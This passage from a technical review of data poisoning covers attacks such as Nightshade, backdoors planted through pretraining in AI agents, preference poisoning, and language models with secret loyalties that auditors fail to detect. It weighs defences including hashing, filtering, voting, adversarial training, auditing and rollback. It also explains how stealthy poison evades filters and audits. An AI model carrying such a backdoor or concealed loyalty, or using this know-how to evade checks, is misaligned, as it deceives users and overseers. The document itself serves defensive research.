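This is at most 0.278, which it reaches when $t$ is about 1.28. An example with a much higher score has almost no loss left to remove, and one with a negative score pulls in the wrong direction, so the attacker can't get around this limit by making an example more extreme.

Suppose the attacker wants a spam filter that gets every honest email wrong by a score of 1, so $t = -1$. Each honest email pulls against the bad filter with a strength of $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. To balance this, he needs at least $0.73/0.278 = 2.6$ poisoned emails for every honest one. That is about 2,600 for 1,000 honest emails and about 2.6 million for a million.

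A less ambitious attacker could aim for a filter that gets every honest email wrong by a score of only 0.1. Each honest email then has a pull of 0.052, and the threshold falls to about 19 poisoned emails per 100 honest ones. So the threshold applies to one bad model and is not a minimum for all attacks on accuracy. The attacker can look for a bad model with a lower threshold, but he may not be able to reach it if the emails have to look normal. Whichever model he picks, the poison he needs grows in proportion to the clean data.

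### A small share of everything, a large share of one concept

An attack that depends on the poisoned share of the training data can still need very few examples if little of that data concerns its target. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on models that generate images from text. For example, to make the model draw a cat when a user asks for a dog, the attacker takes correctly captioned pictures of dogs and alters them subtly, so that a person still sees dogs but the model extracts the features of cats.

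Fewer than 100 of these pictures corrupted the response to a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Such models learn from enormous collections, but most concepts appear in only a tiny fraction of the pictures. Suppose 100 of a million pictures show a particular breed of dog. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned pictures of that breed controls only 0.01% of the collection but half of the pictures from which the model learns what the breed looks like. In the formula above, $c$ therefore counts only the 100 original pictures of the breed.

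The rare-input attack from learning theory works the same way. More data helps against such attacks only if it includes more examples of the rare concept.

Nightshade also transfers between models. Shan, Ding and colleagues tested every pairing of four image generators, designing the poison on one and training the other on it, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in each case. That is a much higher rate than most of the targeted attacks on image classifiers achieved on unknown victims. But all four generators were diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer between versions of one design than between different designs.

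### Whether larger models are safer

Large models usually learn more from each example than small ones, which makes them more useful but could also make them learn faster from poison. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 23 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on data containing up to 2% harmful examples. The larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the Gemma 2 family appeared to be an exception.

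Phantom Transfer shows a similar but weaker tendency. In their test with 30 public figures, Draganov and colleagues trained three Gemma 3 students, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, on identical data. The poison shifted preferences about a larger share of the figures in the largest model than in the two smaller ones.

Differences between model families can be much larger than this. In another test with 20,000 poisoned examples per target, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite president 96% of the time, while Gemma 4 12B, which is nearly as large, did so only 6% of the time. When the target was Catholicism, Gemma was more affected, at 38% compared with 12% for Qwen. A ranking of models by their resistance to one poison may therefore not hold for another.

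*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends these tests to a harder behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on a computer. The backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data and had to survive three further stages of clean training. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

Hu and colleagues' largest experiment isolates the effect of model size, because all the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% share of poison, roughly 500,000 short documents. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the attack's success rate was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were lower but still rose with size, at 2%, 4% and 10.5%. They suggest that larger models are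 better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training.

Small amounts of poison had far less effect here than in the gibberish experiment. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command, whatever their size. With 2,500 and the rare trigger, the largest model ran it on 1.4% of prompts. Either the behaviour is harder to learn or the later training removes most of it, and these results don't show which.

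The results also don't clearly show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data determines the attack's success. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 21% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models. Count alone can't explain these differences because it was the same for all three models, and neither can share, which was highest for the small model and lowest for the large one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for much of the variation. At the 0.1% share, three runs of the same 4-billion-parameter model gave success rates from 4% to 20%.

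The steady rise with size may not continue in much larger models. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports tests of several backdoors in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the results follow no clear pattern. A backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. One that causes wrong classifications worked well at 70 billion but succeeded only 2–15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. The same model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests.

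Size alone does not protect a model from poisoning, and for several behaviours large models are more vulnerable than small ones. But the pretraining experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and the most demanding behaviour has been tested only up to 4 billion. Applying these results to today's largest models means extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested.

### Count or share, by the attacker's goal

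The table lists the amounts of poison that succeeded or failed in these experiments. The last column is best supported in the first two rows, where the researchers varied the amount of clean data over a wide range.

| Attack goal | Amount of poison | Count or share? |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare trigger, through pretraining | 250 documents succeed and 100 fail | Count |
| A switch to German after a rare trigger, through fine-tuning | 50–90 examples for 80% success | Count, but it varies with the learning rate |
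| A harmful action by an agent after a trigger, through fine-tuning | No success below 750 examples | Count, though clean data limit misbehaviour without the trigger |
| An attacker's command run by an agent, through pretraining | 250 documents fail; about 500,000 give 10.5% or 93% success in the largest model, depending on the trigger | Unclear |
| A broad preference with no trigger | 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 work as well as 4,000 in 10,000 | Share, from one small test |
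| Lower accuracy in general | At least 19 or 260 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones in the two spam-filter cases | Share |
| Wrong images for one prompt | Fewer than 100 images | Probably the share of images that show the concept |

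## Design choices that reduce exposure in any architecture

If a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the training set, a developer can't rely on scale for protection, and changing the architecture offers little lasting protection. Developers can reduce exposure in any kind of model by controlling who can write to the training data, limiting how far one contributor can change the model, and planning how to respond when an attack is discovered. None of these choices makes a useful learner strictly poison-proof. They can make attacks harder, but only limiting each example's influence can also give a guarantee in the bounded sense.

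### Controlling who can write to the training data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider with little money could put them there. Both exploit the time between one person checking the data and another copying it.

Many image collections are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose which images later users receive from it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control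 of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. The buyer could not have changed the captions, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

The second weakness affects snapshots of websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Moderators usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it. The researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot if nothing else had stopped the attacker, though they expect bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

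A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, closes the first gap. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool.

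Hash checks also reject pictures that someone has merely resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images that one collection listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would save many of them, but an attacker could design poison that leaves that hash unchanged.

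Curators can make a snapshot safer by holding it back and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. They reported the weakness to Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and Wikimedia acknowledged it.

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, but not that the file was harmless then. A dataset like those used for Phantom Transfer would pass the check because it was poisoned from the start. For synthetic data, a useful provenance record would therefore include which model wrote the answers, what instructions it was given, and who could edit the answers afterwards. Even a perfect record would only identify whom the developer is trusting, not show that they are trustworthy.

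### What filters miss

A developer can also screen the data for examples that look wrong. One early method, which NIST (2025) describes, trains the model with and without each new example and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy. Later methods mostly look for outliers in the data or in the features a network computes from the data.

Filters can work very well when the poison is unusual. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tested three filters on CIFAR-10 against Bullseye Polytope, in a setting where the attack always succeeded against the undefended model. Two of the filters stopped it in every trial with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the researchers had set the filters to look for the correct number of poisons, and this attack gathers its poisons around one point in feature space, where they are easy to find. The same filters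 failed against a backdoor that used a small noisy patch on 5% of the training images. The backdoor succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and 69–80% of the time with one, and two of the filters also lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points.

Geiping and colleagues credit Koh, Steinhardt and Liang with a more general objection. The attacker can use whatever measure of strangeness a filter relies on to design poison examples that score as normal.

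Suppose 900 clean measurements average 100, and a filter deletes anything above 130. An attacker who adds 100 measurements of 1,000 would raise the average to 190, but the filter deletes them all. If the attacker instead adds 100 measurements of 129, the filter keeps them and the average rises to 102.9. With 300 of them, it rises to about 107. The filter greatly reduces the effect of each poisoned example without stopping the attack, so the attacker needs more of them.

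Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied this trade-off in models that predict a number, such as a house price. Their attacker chooses poison to maximise

$$\alpha \times \text{damage} \;-\; (1-\alpha) \times \text{risk of detection},$$

where $\alpha = 1$ means that he cares only about damage and a small $\alpha$ means that he cares mostly about stealth. He knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so he designs the poison on an undefended model and hopes that it transfers to a defended one.

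In tests on four datasets, including loan interest rates and energy use, three defences protected poorly overall against stealthy poison, in both linear models and neural networks. When the attacker cared almost entirely about stealth, most defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all. TRIM, one of the three, is an example of why. It repeatedly fits the model, keeps the points closest to its predictions and drops the rest. Because it has to drop a certain number of points, it drops honest ones if they are noisy enough to lie further from the fitted line than the poison does. In one illustration it rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones.

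These results look more alarming than they are because they compare each defence with an undefended model under the same attack. The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage to undefended models, so a defence that increased the error was often adding to a small one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter called BayesClean, which accounts for the model's uncertainty, and report that it improves on the older filters when the poison is stealthy and plentiful.

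A better filter may not be enough to stop backdoors. NIST cites a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, if every ship photograph in a dataset carries the same photographer's watermark, a network will learn to associate the watermark with ships, and nothing in the pictures shows whether anyone intended that. Every filter therefore relies on an assumption about what attackers do, and the filters that failed on Phantom Transfer relied on the assumption that poison would be visible in single examples.

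### Limiting the influence of any one example or source

Some poison will get through, so it helps to limit each example's influence on the model. Differentially private training caps how far one example can move the parameters in a step, then adds noise. In tests by Geiping and colleagues, the loss of accuracy outweighed the protection. Enough noise to reduce the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 85% also reduced the model's accuracy from 92% to 70%. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data also reduces accuracy, but it gives the developer a certificate.

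It is easy to credit such a vote to the variety of its models, when the protection comes from their separate data. Suppose a bank trains five models of different architectures on the same data and takes a majority vote. If poison succeeds on each model with probability $p$, independently of the others, the vote fails when at least three models fail:

$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

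For $p = 0.7$, this is $0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168$, or about 84%, so the vote is easier to poison than any single model in it. For $p = 0.3$, the vote fails about 16% of the time. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so using different architectures helps only if the poison usually fails on each of them.

Independence is also a poor assumption when all five models learn from the same poisoned data. If they always fail together, the vote fails as often as one model does, 70% or 30% of the time. Much weaker correlation has nearly the same effect. Suppose half of the possible targets are easy and half are hard, and the poison succeeds on each model with probability 0.95 for an easy target and 0.45 for a hard one. The average is still 0.7, and the models fail independently on any given target, but the vote now fails about 70% of the time. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05, which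 average 0.3, it fails about 30% of the time. Compared with independent failures, correlated failures make the vote fail less often in the first case and more often in the second, and in both cases the bank gains nothing over a single model. The experiments on consistently and inconsistently classified aeroplanes showed that targets do differ this much in practice.

Now suppose the bank gives each of the five models its own fifth of the data. Poison confined to two of the parts can affect at most two votes. If the other three models give the right answer, the majority vote is right however effective the poison is, even if all five models have the same architecture.

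This protection holds only if all three clean models are right. If each is right 90% of the time independently, all three are right only 73% of the time. An attacker who can place one example in each of three parts can corrupt a majority of the models, so a vote of five guarantees little against someone who can scatter poison across the whole training set. The protection also depends on the models not sharing a poisoned pretrained network.

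Dividing the training data by website name sends all of a site's pages to one model, so an attacker who owns the site can reach only that model. If the data were divided by document content instead, the site's pages would end up in every part and its owner could reach all the models. The proof behind the voting certificates still works when the data is divided by website, but the attacker's budget is then measured in websites instead of documents, so a thousand poisoned pages on one site use no more of it than one page does. However, the parts become less alike, so the models may disagree more often on clean data. The attacker's natural response is to buy several expired domains, which is a reason to combine this method with hashes.

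### Training against poison

Geiping and colleagues tried to make the network itself less sensitive. Their method borrows from adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion attacks, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. For each small batch of training images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the batch at random into images that will play the poison and images that will play the targets.
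2. Pick a wrong label for the targets.
3. Run a few steps of a real poisoning attack, altering the first group so that training on it would push the targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train the model on the whole batch with the original labels, so that it learns to get the targets right in spite of the poison.

The defender has an advantage over a real attacker here because he designs the poison on the model he is training, so it doesn't have to transfer to another model. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10. The network in the last column was trained only against gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew.

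| Attack | What the victim trained | No defence | Trained against the same attack | Trained against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Everything, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Everything, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | The last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | The last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
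| Hidden-trigger backdoor | The last layer | 56% | 25% | 3% |

The last column is the most encouraging, because it suggests that training against one strong attack gives some protection against others. Where possible, the attackers also knew about the defence and retrained their surrogates with it. But the researchers ran only about 20 trials per attack, so an observed success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 10%.

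Against the Bullseye Polytope attack on the last layer, the defence lowered accuracy from 92% to 89% and made training take five times as long. A weaker setting trained faster but let the attack succeed 70% or 90% of the time. The defender must also assume in advance a limit on how much an attacker can alter each picture, and the network is not trained on larger alterations. All of these tests used small images.

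Geiping and colleagues got their best results against backdoors with a visible patch by using CutMix, a common form of data augmentation that pastes random pieces of other training pictures into each image. It reduced the backdoor's success rate from 70% to 26% when the trigger was a noisy patch, and from 80% to 26% when it was a browser's logo. Accuracy stayed above 91% and training took no longer. A much more complex defense, which searched for the worst possible patch at each step, took six hours instead of 17 minutes and helped far less.

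Developers who fine-tune somebody else's network can benefit from the defence without running it themselves. When the base network had been trained to resist poison and the user then retrained its last layer on poisoned data in the ordinary way, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials instead of 100%.

The easiest choice is to use a simpler or more strongly regularised model wherever it is accurate enough, because its smaller gradients give an attacker less to exploit. This helps most against availability attacks. In Gao and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks, two common techniques for reducing overfitting made no difference.

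### Auditing the finished model

A trained model's behaviour may reveal an attack even when the data look clean. Draganov and colleagues audited models that Phantom Transfer data had trained to express admiration for Ronald Reagan. They asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another language model to judge whether anything seemed off. The judge flagged every evaluation of the poisoned model and 30% of evaluations of a clean one. An auditor with a clean model for comparison could see the difference, but one without it might dismiss a poisoned model's answers as ordinary oddities or raise false alarms about clean models.

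Two other audits did worse. One, which starts the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and lets the model finish the sentence, gave mixed results. The other, Petri, is an automated framework in which one language model questions the model being tested over several turns and another grades the conversation. Its scores barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. The first two audits also became much less reliable when the preference depended on a trigger, as expected if the auditor never mentions the trigger.

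The problem is most serious for secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for models that advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without disclosing this to their users, operators or auditors. Their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen models to favour someone under narrow conditions. Auditors with realistic resources who could only talk to the models failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form.

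Kwon and colleagues argue that defenders have one advantage because a hidden loyalty must have a beneficiary. Auditors can list plausible beneficiaries, test the model in situations where their interests are at stake, and repeat each test with other names. A model that treats one name differently from comparable names deserves a closer look. This method can miss a beneficiary who isn't on the list, and a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

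An auditor with access to a model's parameters can compare its activations on the same texts before and after fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues suggest this check but did not test it. If the training data was supposed to teach brevity, the activations should differ mostly in ways related to brevity, and a component related to Reagan or Catholicism would need explaining. The comparison requires a trusted earlier version, so it can't reveal poison from pretraining, and a backdoor may not affect the activations on texts that lack its trigger. Customers who fine-tune a model through a developer's online service usually can't see the activations.

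Older methods of inspection share the second weakness. Some try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small patch that reliably changes a classifier's answers. According to NIST, researchers designed most defences against backdoors for convolutional image networks and fixed triggers, and triggers that depend on meaning would be harder to find. Another method trains a classifier to recognise poisoned models, but this requires thousands of example models.

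### Tracing, rolling back and retraining

A poisoning attack missed during training may still be discovered once the model is in use. For this situation, NIST recommends poison forensics, a set of techniques that trace the model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible. These techniques are useful only if the developer has kept the training data. If the developer also has a record of the data's provenance, they can find what else came from the same source.

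The developer also needs an earlier version of the model to return to. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training and record its loss on held-out data each time, so a sudden drop in quality after someone tampers with the parameters is easy to see. Poison that leaves general performance intact would not show up this way, so in that case the snapshots are useful for recovery rather than detection.

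How much retraining a snapshot avoids depends on when the poison entered. Suppose a training run lasts 60 days with a snapshot every day, and the developer traces the problem to a source he added on day 40. He can return to the snapshot from day 39, remove the source and repeat the last 21 days. If the poisoned documents were scattered through the data from the first day, every snapshot contains some of their influence and he has to restart from the beginning. Voting also helps, because poison that reached only one part of the data requires retraining only one model.

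### Which defences to put in place first

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) orders defences by how secure the developer already is. Forethought is a research organisation, and its note concerns an attacker who uses poisoned data to make a very capable AI system secretly loyal to him. It describes three situations:

- Under Plan C, the developer audits its trained models but can't reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with another. The note's author suspects that leading companies are in this position today.
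- Under Plan B, the developer also prevents such replacements.
- Under Plan A, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into training, so that it can filter the data beforehand and consult it during audits.

An attacker who can swap the finished model does not need to poison anything, so better filters and audits would be wasted until the developer has prevented such a swap. Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term solution and expects Plan B to prove insufficient, because an attacker who can insert unrecorded data has too strong a position. It would still give Plan B about 55% of additional research effort, Plan A 40% and Plan C 5%, since companies may not have Plan A in place if very capable systems arrive within a few years. The author calls the note rough and the percentages a guess. *AI Integrity* adds that it is unclear whether poisoning pretraining data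 could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

Forethought also suggests keeping the details of filters and audits secret from most staff, so that an insider can't practise attacks against them. This may well delay an attacker, but a defence that depends on secrecy can offer only practical protection.

Kwon and colleagues advise developers to treat training as a security matter and to trust nobody with access to it by default, including executives. They want governments to invest in evaluation methods, buy AI systems from several vendors, and get their testing tools from someone other than the maker of the system being tested. The last recommendation addresses the danger that a monitor can be as vulnerable as the model it monitors. They cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens a chatbot for harmful content.

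The advice to use several vendors has the same problem as the five models. Systems from different companies give independent protection only if their training data are separate, and companies that collect the same web pages or fine-tune on the same public dataset may all train on the same poisoned examples. A government that wants real diversity would have to ask vendors about their data as well as their models.

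NIST's current guidance (Vassilev et al., March 2025) gives different advice for each type of attack. For availability attacks, it lists monitoring, data cleaning and more robust training. For targeted attacks, which it describes as especially hard to stop, it emphasizes access control, provenance and integrity checks more, and mentions differential privacy while warning that it can reduce accuracy. It lists the most defences for backdoors, but notes that stronger ones are still needed.

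| Principle | Attacks addressed | Main cost | Does it depend on architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control who can write to the data, and verify copies | Any poison from outsiders, but not from a trusted supplier | Lost data, delay and record-keeping | No |
| Filter the data | Poison that looks unusual | Lost honest examples; can do more harm than good against stealthy poison | Only if the filter uses a network's features |
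| Limit the influence of each example or source | Any attack within the budget | Lower accuracy and, for voting, many models | Voting does not; differentially private training as tested here needs gradients |
| Train against poison | Targeted attacks and some backdoors | About five times the training time and a few points of accuracy | Yes, it needs gradients, and the tests covered only image networks |
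| Prefer simpler or more regularised models | Mainly availability attacks | Lower accuracy on hard tasks | The principle is general, but the benefit varies |
| Audit the model | Broad changes in behaviour; much weaker against triggers | False alarms and the need for a clean comparison | Questioning does not; methods that look inside the model do |
| Trace, roll back and retrain | Any attack, once someone has noticed it | Storage and repeated training | No, though the tracing technique may |
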